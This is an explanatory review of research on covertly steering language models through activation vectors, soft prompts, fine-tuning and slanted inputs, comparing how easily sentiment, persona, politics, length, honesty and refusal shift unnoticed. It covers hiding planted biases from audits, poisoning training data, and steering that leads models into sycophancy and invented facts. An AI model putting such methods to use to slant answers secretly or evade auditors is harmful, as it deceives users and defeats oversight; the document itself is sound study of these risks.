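# Which behaviours of language models are easiest to steer covertly

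## What covert steering is and how ease is measured

A large language model generates text by predicting it piece by piece. The same model can present the same facts cheerfully or gloomily, briefly or at length, and with a left-wing or right-wing slant. A developer, a user or an outsider can steer it from one manner to another. This steering is covert when the person affected doesn't notice it, because the answers stay relevant and plausible.

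The research covers six kinds of shift often enough to compare them. Each is a shift in a behavioural dimension, meaning a property of a model's answers that someone can score and change.

| Dimension | What a scorer looks at | Example of a shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | How positive or negative the answer sounds | Flat sales figures become "steady" instead of "stagnant" |
| Persona | The character the answers project | A neutral homework helper takes on the manner of a strict schoolteacher |
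| Political stance | Which side's framing and conclusions the answer favours | An explanation of rent caps opens with the harm to landlords and leaves tenants to the last line |
| Verbosity | Length relative to content | Two sentences grow into two paragraphs that contain the same facts |
| Honesty | Whether the answer is true and candid | A weak business plan gets praise because its author seems proud of it |
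| Refusal | Whether the model declines the request | The model turns down a harmless question about sharpening kitchen knives |

Verbosity is a matter of style, meaning how an answer is expressed, and sentiment mostly is too. Political stance and honesty are closer to values, which are preferences about what matters or what should be done that show up consistently across different questions. One slanted answer about rent caps is therefore weak evidence that a model's values have changed.

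### When a shift counts as covert

A steered answer has to meet the hidden objective and still be a proper answer to the question. *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) states these as two yes-or-no conditions for images altered to slant a model's answers, and they apply equally well to any other method of steering. The second condition compares the answer only with what the person asked, since a person who gets an incorrect or irrelevant reply will suspect that something is wrong.

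Suppose someone asks, "Can I repot my fern in January?" An unsteered model might reply, "You can, but spring is better, because roots recover slowly in winter." If the hidden objective is a slightly warmer tone, the reply might become, "You can! If you're able to wait until spring, though, the roots will recover faster and your fern will thank you." The advice is the same but the tone is warmer, so the steering worked. It is also covert, because the fern's owner has no unsteered reply to compare it with.

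Now suppose the hidden objective is to reply in Spanish. "Puedes, pero es mejor esperar a la primavera" ("You can, but it's better to wait until spring") fully meets that objective, and the gardening advice is still sound. But the asker wrote in English and may not read Spanish, so the reply isn't a proper answer for them. Even a fluent Spanish speaker would notice the switch at the first word.

This verdict depends on reading the second condition strictly. Zhang and colleagues used an automated judge that checked only relevance, and it passed at least 95% of answers steered towards a chosen language. A high relevance score is therefore necessary for covertness but far from sufficient.

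Steering can also fail when the model shows the intended behaviour but no longer answers the question. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, towards 50 behaviours and scored trait expression, relevance and coherence separately, each out of 100. Personality traits had an average trait expression score of 90.8. Across all the steered answers, however, relevance averaged 44.0, compared with roughly 80 when the prompt asked for the behaviour, and coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88. Many of those answers would have shown the trait but also revealed the steering.

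Whether anyone notices also depends on who is looking. A user normally sees one answer and has no baseline to compare it with, while a developer or auditor can run thousands of questions and compare versions of a model. *Distill to Detect* (2026) points out that an auditor still doesn't know what the bias is or which questions would reveal it, whereas whoever planted it knows its topic and can check that the model appears unbiased on other topics. An automated audit detected the two hidden biases in that paper only 37% and 33% of the time.

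The model itself is the remaining party that could notice the steering. Here, "noticing" means only that the model's output, or some measurement of its internal state, indicates that an intervention occurred. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) argues that models can, to some extent, monitor their own internal activity.

A shift in a model's behaviour can be known to one party and hidden from another. If a company instructs its assistant to speak well of the company's products, the developer knows and the instruction is in the text the model processes, so only the customer is unaware. If somebody secretly adds slanted examples to a training set, the developer may not know either.

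### How a behaviour gets moved

A model works on tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Within each layer an attention component moves information between token positions, and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the result as a shared channel, the residual stream. Every component reads the current vector, computes something and adds its output back, so that (leaving aside some rescaling)

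vector after layer *n* = initial vector + everything the components up to layer *n* have added.

These running vectors are the model's activations. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, each has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Each layer adds to the vector, so anything an outsider adds at layer 13 carries forward to the later layers.

The usual way to find a steering vector relies on the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in the space of activations. For example, an operator can average the model's activations on a set of cheerful answers, do the same for a matching set of gloomy ones, and subtract the gloomy average from the cheerful one. The resulting steering vector, *v*, points from gloomy to cheerful. During generation, the operator replaces each activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. A negative *α* steers towards gloomy answers instead.

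The evidence for such directions is good but patchy. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that found them for film-review sentiment, honesty, liberal or conservative perspective, and refusal. It also lists counterexamples, such as models representing the days of the week as a circle. Not every concept is a direction, so researchers have to check each concept in each model. Barez and colleagues point out that a vector can turn refusal up and down without capturing everything in the model that affects refusal.

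Adding vectors to activations, known as activation steering, is one of four channels through which someone can shift a model's behaviour. The channels differ most in the access they require, and activation steering requires the most. Akar (2026) explains in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* that it takes full access to the model's weights (the numbers fixed in training) and the ability to alter activations at every step of generation, which rules out anyone who can only reach the model through a chat window. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the effect ends when the operator stops adding the vector.

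A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors that takes the place of words at a model's input. These vectors don't have to match any token in the model's vocabulary. Learning a soft prompt normally requires access to the model's weights, and using one requires a way to feed vectors in directly. Outsiders can't do that, but if the model accepts images, they can partly control its input vectors by altering an image.

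Steering a model through ordinary inputs requires no inside access. Anyone who can write an instruction, web page or document that the model later processes can try to shift its answers.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small dataset. This changes the model's weights, so it affects every user of that version. Whoever runs the training needs the weights or access to a provider's training service, but someone who only supplies the data needs neither. The data may also look harmless. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) passed biases from one model to another through seemingly innocuous text that the biased model had generated.

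### Four measures of ease

"Easiest to steer" can mean several things, most obviously the largest shift in behaviour for a given effort. For activation steering, this is steerability, the change in behaviour per unit of intervention strength. But effort is hard to measure even within activation steering. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, notes that activations differ in typical size between layers and between models, so the same *α* can be a weak intervention in one place and a strong one in another. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activations at that layer. No comparable conversion exists between a vector, a paragraph of text and a thousand training examples. More effort also does not always produce a larger shift. Bas and Novak found that as strength increased, the target trait rose, peaked and then declined, while relevance and coherence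 fell throughout.

Ease of steering also depends on how reliably a vector works across inputs. A vector that moves every answer by 10 points has the same average effect as one that moves half of them by 40 and the other half by −20, but the first is easier to use. Inputs on which a steering vector produces the opposite of the intended effect are called anti-steerable. A vector that works on one task may also fail on another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that steering vectors convey some traits poorly, and that a vector transfers to a new task only to the extent that the trait fits that task naturally.

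Whether a large shift is usable depends most often on how much it damages the rest of the answer. Raj steered four models towards and away from seven behaviours, giving 56 combinations, and checked which could stay within a fixed loss of accuracy on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. With a limit of one percentage point, 24 combinations had a usable setting, but only 9 of those stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 55 had a usable setting and 40 of those stayed within it. Raj acknowledges that cautious statistics, rather than real damage, may explain part of the low count under the one-point limit. The three tests also missed some damage, since accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems that the limit did not cover fell by about 10 points on average, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations.

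Damage includes spillover, an unintended change in one behaviour caused by steering another. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite texts and measured two kinds of error separately. One was changing the requested quality too much or too little, and the other was changing qualities nobody had asked to change. When they asked for text that was harder to read, it also became more formal. For the best of the Llama 3 models, the median share of the change that was unrequested was about 0.72, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). These requests were made openly. In a covert shift, the same spillover would make the answer worse and leave another trace to detect.

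The last measure of ease is the chance that someone notices the steering, either in the model's answer or in whatever produced it, such as an odd document, a training file or altered weights. Stronger steering tends to be harder to hide. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (Ye, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of training text that nudge a model towards a chosen answer, and found that an outside judge could identify the target most often in the most effective kind.

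A dimension can easily score high on one of the four measures and low on another. A pirate persona is a large shift that any reader will notice in the first line, whereas almost nobody will notice a shift as small as a 10% increase in length. A political slant may appear only on political questions, so its average effect across all questions looks negligible and an audit is more likely to miss it. How noticeable a change in refusal is depends on its direction, since users know when they receive an unwarranted refusal but may see nothing unusual in an answer that the model would normally have withheld.

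The scoring also adds bias. Most studies use another language model to grade the answers, and Bas and Novak warn that its scores may conflate how detectable a trait is with how well the steering worked, so that caricature scores higher than a subtle, realistic shift. Ranking behaviours by these scores will then tend to undervalue the subtle shifts suited to covert steering.

### Why scores from different studies do not pool

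Averages of published scores for steering sentiment and refusal cannot be compared directly, because the scores do not measure the same thing. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that earlier benchmarks define their concepts and format their data so differently that comparison is difficult. Their own results show that two papers could report very different scores for the steerability of personality, depending on how each defined the target. They graded expression of a target from 0 to 4. On Gemma 2 9B, a simple mean-difference vector scored 3.16 for personality when the target was a general disposition, such as autonomy, but 0.05 when it was a specific wording, such as the phrase "self-authored".

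How easy a trait appears to steer also depends on how a study combines its grades. Xu and colleagues grade instruction-following and fluency as well as the trait, then take the harmonic mean of all three, which a single low grade pulls down sharply. An answer graded 4 for the trait and 4 and 1 for the other two scores 2.0, compared with 3.0 under an ordinary average and 4 in a study that reports only the trait score.

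The format of the test may be the most serious obstacle. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), researchers mostly evaluate steering with multiple-choice questions, and its effect on free text remains understudied. The two formats can give conflicting results. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested published vectors for two Llama 2 models in both formats. The refusal vector produced a large gain in multiple choice but none in free text. The vector for sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, produced a clear gain in free text but none in multiple choice.

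Gao and colleagues found one possible cause in a separate experiment on social norms. When they reassigned the answer letters, the vectors tended to keep pushing towards the old letter rather than the meaning it had stood for. A second dataset on everyday morals showed the opposite pattern, so this does not always happen, but researchers cannot rule it out from a multiple-choice score alone.

A claim that sentiment is easier to steer than refusal is therefore strongest when one study measured both in free text, on the same models and with the same scorer. Without such a study, the claim is better supported if several studies using different scales rank the two in the same order.

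## Activation steering: which behaviours move and why

Researchers have come closest to a fair ranking of behaviours with activation steering, because several groups have each steered dozens of behaviours on one model and scored them all in the same way. The rankings still disagree in places. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group built its steering vectors and how far it let steering degrade the model's answers.

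### Building a vector and measuring its effect

The usual method starts with pairs of texts that differ only in the target behaviour. For short-sightedness about rewards, one test question gives the model a choice between (A) 100 dollars after a week and (B) 10 dollars now. The operator runs the question through the model twice, first with "B" already in place as the answer and then with "A", and records the activation at the answer letter each time. Subtracting the "A" activation from the "B" activation removes most of what the two runs have in common. The remainder reflects the short-sighted choice, but also the difference between the letters A and B. To cancel out the effect of the letters, the operator varies which one stands for the short-sighted option from one question to the next.

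Averaging over *N* such pairs gives the steering vector:

*v* = (1/*N*) × the sum over all pairs of [*a*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *a*(*x*, *y*⁻)]

Here *x* is the question, *y*⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, *y*⁻ is the answer that doesn't, and *a* is the activation at one chosen layer. Computing the steering vector doesn't take much data. Joschka Braun's 2025 master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used cosine similarity to compare vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. On most of the 36 datasets, 100 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.9.

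The operator then adds *αv* at the chosen layer. The choice matters, but the best layer varies little between behaviours. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer of two chat models and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B.

They also proposed the measure of steerability that later studies adopted. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The model's propensity towards a behaviour on one question is then

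propensity = logit(*y*⁺) − logit(*y*⁻).

Tan and colleagues computed the average propensity at seven strengths, from *α* = −1.5 to *α* = 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. Its slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means each extra unit of strength widens the gap between the two logits by 2. If the slope is negative, the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

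A dataset's slope is the average of the slopes for its individual questions, so it can hide inputs that move the wrong way. Suppose a model is undecided on 100 questions, so that it gives each of the two answers a 50% chance. One vector has a slope of 1.5 on every question. At *α* = 1 it raises the probability of the target answer to 82% on all of them. Another vector has a slope of 4 on 50 of the questions and −1 on the other 50. Its average slope is also 1.5:

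(50 × 4 + 50 × (−1)) / 100 = 1.5

At a steering strength of *α* = 1, the target answer has a probability of 98% on the first 50 questions and 27% on the second 50, an average of about 63%. Raising *α* to 1.5 doesn't help, because the probability on the second 50 drops to 18%.

### Steerability varies within a behaviour as well as between behaviours

Real steering vectors can behave like the second one in that example. Tan and colleagues built vectors for 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them from a large collection of model-written questions about personality, opinions and potentially dangerous tendencies. In every dataset, the slopes for individual questions varied widely and some were negative. In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that their slopes were negative. The vector for accepting a harmless change to the model's goals worked comparatively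 well, with most questions clustered around a high slope. For short-sightedness about rewards, the questions fell into two clusters.

*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model's behaviour in the wrong direction on about a third of all inputs, with individual datasets ranging from 3% to 50%.

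The answer letters explain part of this unreliability. Although Tan and colleagues balanced the letters in the training pairs, some vectors still moved answers further when the target answer was "A", and others when it was "B". In yes-or-no datasets, the models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes". These biases affect how far an answer moves, so correcting for a model's initial preference for one letter doesn't remove them. Free text has no answer letters, so some of the unreliability may disappear outside multiple-choice tests. But in many datasets, the letters and the yes-or-no wording left most of the variation unexplained.

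Largely the same datasets were easy to steer in both models. This is the more useful result for ranking behaviours, because a general ranking would be hopeless if the order depended mainly on the model. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order, even though they differ in size, design and training data. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. But a dataset's steerability can depend on its wording as well as the behaviour it tests. Both models answered the same questions in the same format, so a badly worded dataset would be hard to steer on either.

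A covert operator also needs a vector that keeps working when users write things the operator didn't foresee. To test this, Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied vectors built without those instructions. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but it was weaker on average, especially for Qwen. Vectors also tended to transfer better between two settings if the unsteered model behaved similarly in both, although this relationship was weak. This is a difficulty for operators, who usually want a behaviour that the model wouldn't show by itself.

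### Fifty behaviours in free text

Bas and Novak ran the broadest comparison of behaviours in free text. Their 50 behaviours fall into five categories:

- personality traits, from the "Big Five" of academic psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism)
- misalignment behaviours, such as deception, sycophancy and making things up
- persona archetypes, such as a pirate or a vegan advocate
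- public figures, such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing
- style and format cues, such as capital letters or double spacing

They built each vector from 200 examples, pairing 20 questions with five prompts that called for the behaviour and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour. They added the vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they put a plain "You are ..." instruction before each question. GPT-4.1 then graded how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

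| Category | Steering vector | Prompting the same model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Results for style and format cues varied too much to summarise in one figure. Steering worked well for double spacing but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. Results also varied widely within the other categories. Steering scored more than 60 points above prompting for making things up, but 40 to 60 points below it for the personas of Marie Curie and a doctor. The large gain may be due as much to the prompt as to the vector, since a one-line instruction to make things up probably works poorly.

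Bas and Novak explain the pattern by distinguishing dispositions from knowledge. A disposition such as neuroticism affects how a model says everything, so adding a fixed vector can strengthen it. Imitating Marie Curie depends largely on facts, and a vector can't supply facts that the model isn't already drawing on. This explanation works well for the behaviours at the two ends of the table, but less well for writing in capital letters, which requires no knowledge. Bas and Novak suggest that strict formatting fails instead because it requires planning.

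Their second experiment makes the middle of the table doubtful. It varied the steering strength from 1 to 20 and produced the rise and fall described earlier, with the peak at low to moderate strengths. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting cues, benefited from stronger steering. Persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner, which is nearly the reverse of the order in the table.

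Bas and Novak don't reconcile the two results. Excessive steering strength in the main comparison wouldn't explain the difference, because it should have hurt personality traits more than archetypes. The only result that holds in both experiments is that public figures rank last. The claim that a personality trait is easier to steer than a pirate persona therefore needs evidence from other work.

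A high trait score also doesn't mean that the steering would go unnoticed, because the steered answers lost so much relevance and coherence. More data seems to limit this damage. For the vegan persona that Bas and Novak plot as an example, vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while vectors from larger datasets could be applied more strongly before the text became incoherent. They judge that about 10 examples are enough to find the direction and that 100 or more reduce the noise in it.

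### Why some behaviours have a usable direction

A steering vector shifts the model's activations in the same way on every input, so it should work best when every input needs roughly the same shift. Braun's thesis tests this on the 36 multiple-choice datasets with two measurements that an operator can take before steering.

Directional agreement is one property that differs between datasets that are easy to steer and those that are hard. Each pair of examples has its own activation difference, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Braun took the cosine similarity between each difference and the vector, then averaged the results. The differences mostly pointed the same way as the vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, but were scattered in the hardest, with some at right angles to the vector.

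Scattered differences also cancel out when averaged, which shortens the steering vector. A typical individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable, where averaging removed most of what the pairs contained.

The other measurement is how well the examples separate along the steering vector. Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the positive and negative averages, which gives each activation a single number, and then computed

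*d*′ = |*μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻| / √(½(*σ*₊² + *σ*₋²)),

where *μ*⁺ and *μ*⁻ are the averages of the two groups along the line and *σ*₊ and *σ*₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages lie 10 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 2, *d*′ is 5 and the groups hardly overlap. With the same averages and standard deviations of 10, *d*′ is only 1 and many positive examples lie among the negative ones. A fixed push along the line then carries some activations across the gap and leaves others in the wrong group.

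Both measurements correlated significantly with steerability and with the share of anti-steerable inputs. By contrast, Bas and Novak found that the separation between positive and negative examples did not predict the final trait score across their 50 behaviours (the correlation was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero).

The two results probably don't contradict each other, because they concern different quantities. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as the difference between positive and negative activations and in another as the difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. Neither version reflects the spread within each group or whether the individual differences point the same way, so the two cases above, with *d*′ of 5 and 1, would score as equally well separated. The gap in trait scores also measures only how different the example texts look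 to a grader, not the model's internal state.

The studies also used different kinds of examples. Bas and Novak drew out each behaviour with explicit instructions, while Braun's main results come from questions with only an answer letter filled in. When Braun also tried instructions, the activation differences agreed much more closely, but steering didn't improve. For most datasets, the vector from only 10 pairs had a similarity above 0.95 to the vector from all the pairs. This may be because all the pairs share the difference between two instructions, which makes them look consistent whether or not the behaviour itself has a consistent direction. If so, geometric measurements on examples like those of Bas and Novak would predict steering poorly even if they included the spread.

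Better training prompts don't seem to make an unreliable steering vector reliable. Braun and colleagues compared seven ways of writing the prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and filled-in answers. The vectors pointed in different directions, with similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet they performed about equally well on average and did better or worse on the same datasets. With every type of prompt, the vector shifted the model's behaviour the wrong way on 29% to 43% of inputs. This suggests that the difficulty lies in how the model represents the behaviour. But all the tests used the filled-in-answer format, which may have favoured vectors trained on it.

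Braun found that trained classifiers could separate the positive and negative examples almost completely in less steerable datasets. This is weak evidence that the model represents even the difficult behaviours clearly, along a direction that the mean difference misses. With 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions, some direction will nearly always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random.

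The evidence for the two predictors is also correlational, and it comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. Braun notes that agreement, separation and successful steering could all result from the model representing a behaviour as a single direction. The cause hardly matters to an operator choosing among behaviours, as long as the predictors also work for free text, which these experiments didn't test.

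### Vectors against prompts and fine-tuning

Whether a behaviour counts as easy to steer with a vector also depends on how well other methods steer it. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, compared prompting, vectors and fine-tuning on emotions and personality traits. To test emotions, they gave the model open-ended tasks, such as continuing a story about a late-night text from an unknown number, and had GPT-4o label the emotion in the responses. They also asked the model to pick its current emotional state from a list. The table shows their results for representative methods on Llama 3.1 8B.

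| Method | Free text shows target emotion (%) | Model picks target emotion from list (%) | Fluency (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 |
| One-line prompt | 74.6 | 100 | 4.9 |
| Prompt with example statements, high intensity | 87.3 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Mean-difference vector at two middle layers | 74.6 | 98.6 | 4.3 |
| Classifier-based vector at every layer, high strength | 92.4 | 33.8 | 2.4 |
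| Fine-tuning on emotional text | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred and rejected answers | 57.8 | 34.0 | 4.5 |

The mean-difference vector did exactly as well as a one-line prompt in free text, but with some loss of fluency. Bas and Novak, who also used a one-line prompt, found a near tie for personality traits. A prompt with example statements was clearly better than the vector. So whether vectors "match prompting" depends largely on how much effort goes into the prompt.

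Vectors do have one advantage over prompts for covert use, which is finer control. Adding words like "slightly" or "intensely" to a prompt only partly changed the strength of the emotion, while the emotion rose steadily with the strength of the vector. In one demonstration, the model continues a story about Carlos, who notices Dana whispering. At a strength of 2, the vector for sadness adds a touch of insecurity that would pass unnoticed. At 3.5, Carlos is sad and lonely. At 5, the point of view slips from "him" to "I'm" in the middle of a sentence, which a reader would notice.

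Personality traits moved less evenly than emotions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues scored each of the Big Five traits using a multiple-choice questionnaire, the model's responses to everyday dilemmas, and a classifier that rated its wording. On the wording test, extraversion was the easiest trait to shift, probably because it has stable markers such as social verbs and energetic adverbs. Openness was the hardest because unsteered models already write in the abstract, exploratory way that the classifier scores as open.

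The agreeableness vector made the models' tone warmer but didn't reliably produce the considerate commitments that the questionnaire counts as agreeable. This suggests that style is easier to steer than values, but the comparison isn't clean because the unsteered models were already very agreeable and had little room to become more so.

The ranking of methods also depended on the test. Fine-tuning did well on the extraversion questionnaire but poorly on the dilemma and wording tests, where a steering vector applied at a few middle layers matched or beat the best prompt. Prompts with example statements pushed nearly every dilemma response to the top of the extraversion scale. This is strong steering, but a person who saw more than a couple of these responses would probably notice it.

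### Larger models and stricter comparisons

Banayeeanzade and colleagues repeated the emotion tests on Llama 3.1 70B, which is nearly nine times the size of the main model, and on two models with 4 billion parameters, and found the same broad pattern. On the 70B model, the strongest vector produced the target emotion in 91.5% of free texts, slightly more than the best prompt's 89.5%. But fluency dropped from 4.7 to 2.5 with the vector and to 3.8 with the prompt. Fine-tuning produced the target emotion in only about 60% of texts but left fluency at 4.7.

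On the two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, fine-tuning produced the target emotion in about 84% of texts, with fluency of 4.3 and 4.4. The strongest prompts produced it in 93% to 94% of texts, but with a fluency of only 3.5. Fine-tuning may well be the better choice for these models if the aim is a shift that nobody notices.

The best layer and the useful strengths for a steering vector differ between models, so an operator has to search for both again with each new model. The useful strengths were 3 to 9 on the 70B model, 20 to 40 on Qwen3 4B and 1,000 to 1,800 on Gemma 3 4B. Steering an emotion also changed untargeted behaviours, such as how toxic the answers were.

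Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, made a stricter comparison by matching the coherence of steered and prompted answers. They steered three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters towards three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up), adjusting the steering strength until coherence was equal. Mean-difference vectors did badly under this condition, with an average trait score of 30.2 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 95.7 for prompting. Even with coherence allowed to fall to 80 out of 100, the vectors reached only 49.8.

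This is hard to reconcile with Bas and Novak's finding, on the same model, that vectors steer misalignment behaviours slightly better than prompts do. The sets of traits and the prompts differ, but the most likely explanation is that Bas and Novak compared trait scores without matching coherence. The matched comparison is the relevant one for covert steering, and it suggests that plain vectors can move these behaviours only moderately before coherence noticeably drops.

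The limit belongs to the plain vector, though, and not to activation steering as such. Heyman and Vandeputte measured what a prompt does to a model's activations and found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a plain vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained a replacement that sets the strength separately for each token:

new activation = *h* + *α* × *λ*(*h*) × *z*

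Here *z* is a direction, and *λ*(*h*) is a small function that takes the current activation *h* and returns a strength of zero or more. Both are trained to reproduce the changes that a successful prompt causes.

On Llama 3.1 8B, with coherence still matched to that of prompting, training the vector this way at constant strength raised the trait score from 30.2 to 50.1. Letting the strength vary by token raised it to 74.7, and doing so at every layer raised it to 96.4, just above prompting. A trained vector of constant strength at every layer reached 91.3, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on varying the strength. An operator with full access to a model can therefore get roughly the effect of a good prompt without leaving any instruction in the text.

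Formatting was harder to steer. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested formatting instructions on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Without any instruction or steering, 7% to 12% of answers complied, compared with 62% to 86% with a prompt. An earlier method that adapts the strength of a mean-difference vector to each token reached 20% to 39%. Their own single-layer version reached 55% to 66% after they trained it to reproduce the prompted answers instead of the activations behind them. Some of these instructions contain a detail that a single direction can't specify. For example, a vector can push a model towards dividing its answer into sections, but it can't set the number of sections to three.

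## Sentiment, verbosity, politics, honesty and refusal under activation steering

The best evidence on these five behaviours comes from separate studies with different models and scales, so the fairest comparison is how far steering shifts each behaviour before the answers become incoherent.

### Sentiment shifts smoothly until the model invents facts

Summaries are a good test of covert changes in tone because the source text fixes the facts. A model can only make a summary warmer by choosing which facts to include, changing the wording or inventing material. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They derived the sentiment vector from 100 pairs of sentences, one positive and one negative, on the same topic. They also steered readability,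 toxicity (hostile or offensive language) and topical focus (how much a summary dwells on a chosen subject).

Sentiment rose steadily with steering strength, and two automated scorers, a word list and a trained classifier, gave similar results. The table shows average scores for news summaries by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that was prompted for more or less of each property. "More" readability means simpler language.

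| Property | Vector at −2 | Vector at −1 | Prompt for less | Neutral prompt | Prompt for more | Vector at 1 | Vector at 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Topical focus | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Readability (lower is simpler) | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
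| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

At a strength of 1, the sentiment vector shifted sentiment slightly less than a prompt asking for positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints. At a strength of 2, it shifted sentiment about two and a half times as far as the prompt, but this advantage was limited to small models. On larger models, steering and prompting were about equally effective, and prompting hardly affected the quality of the summaries.

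Strong steering lowers text quality, which limits how much of that range is usable. With sentiment steering, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's summaries matched human-written ones about equally well at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, and less well outside that range. Strengths above 2 or below −2 substantially damaged the text in every model, although less so in larger models.

As steering strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the tone, such as a happy event that the source didn't mention, and then repeated words associated with the target. Readers would notice the repetition, but they often read a summary instead of the source, so they could easily miss the invented facts. These inventions also made the answers less honest, even though the intervention targeted tone. Readability steering caused much less invention, probably because it mainly changes the wording.

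Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength reached about 2, and at that strength the text often broke down into repeated toxic words. Braun and colleagues attribute the resistance to safety training, which teaches models to avoid such language.

Combining a steering vector with a prompt reduces the strength required. On Gemma 3 12B, a vector at strength 0.5 plus a matching prompt moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in either direction. With the vector alone, this took a strength of about 1.5. The combination keeps the operator well inside the safe range, but anyone with access to the prompt can read the instruction.

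Sentiment steering also somewhat reduces ability on unrelated tasks. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on school mathematics when sentiment had shifted, in most runs, by half the maximum amount. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. An auditor might detect this loss with a mathematics test, but a user asking for a product description would never see it.

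### Answers lengthen more easily than they shorten

Researchers have steered answer length with vectors since at least 2024. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) subtracted the activations for a request without a length instruction from those for the same request with one. They used the difference to make answers progressively shorter.

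Bhandari and Wade show most clearly where this fails. They built vectors from pairs of verbose and terse answers, then counted the tokens in the step-by-step answers of four models. They counted runaway and empty answers as failures and left them out of the length figures.

| Model | Strengths with few failures | Greatest shortening before collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6 to 8 | about 30% |
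| Mistral 7B | −4 to 4 | about 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −40 to 40 | about 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −200 to 200 | about 12% |

Answers lengthened gradually as steering strength increased. At a strength of 40, Qwen's median answer grew 27%, from 203 tokens to 258. Stronger steering made answers much longer, and eventually the model never stopped. Shortening had almost no gradual range, because answers became only a little shorter before the model returned nothing, which any user would notice. On Mistral, the safe range ended about one step of the test grid before failure.

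These percentages are rough because the experiment used only about 10 prompts at each strength. It also measured the length of the reasoning, and a longer chain of reasoning may contain extra steps instead of padding.

Other work supports the idea that models represent length in a form that a vector can change. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from the activations, to predict the length of an answer. On natural-language datasets, predictions made before the model had written a word had 12% to 43% less error than always guessing the median length. Steering Llama 3.1 8B along a probe's direction changed the average length of its answers to mathematics problems from 227 tokens to as few as 155 or as many as 283. The 32% reduction is close to the limit that Bhandari and Wade found for the same model.

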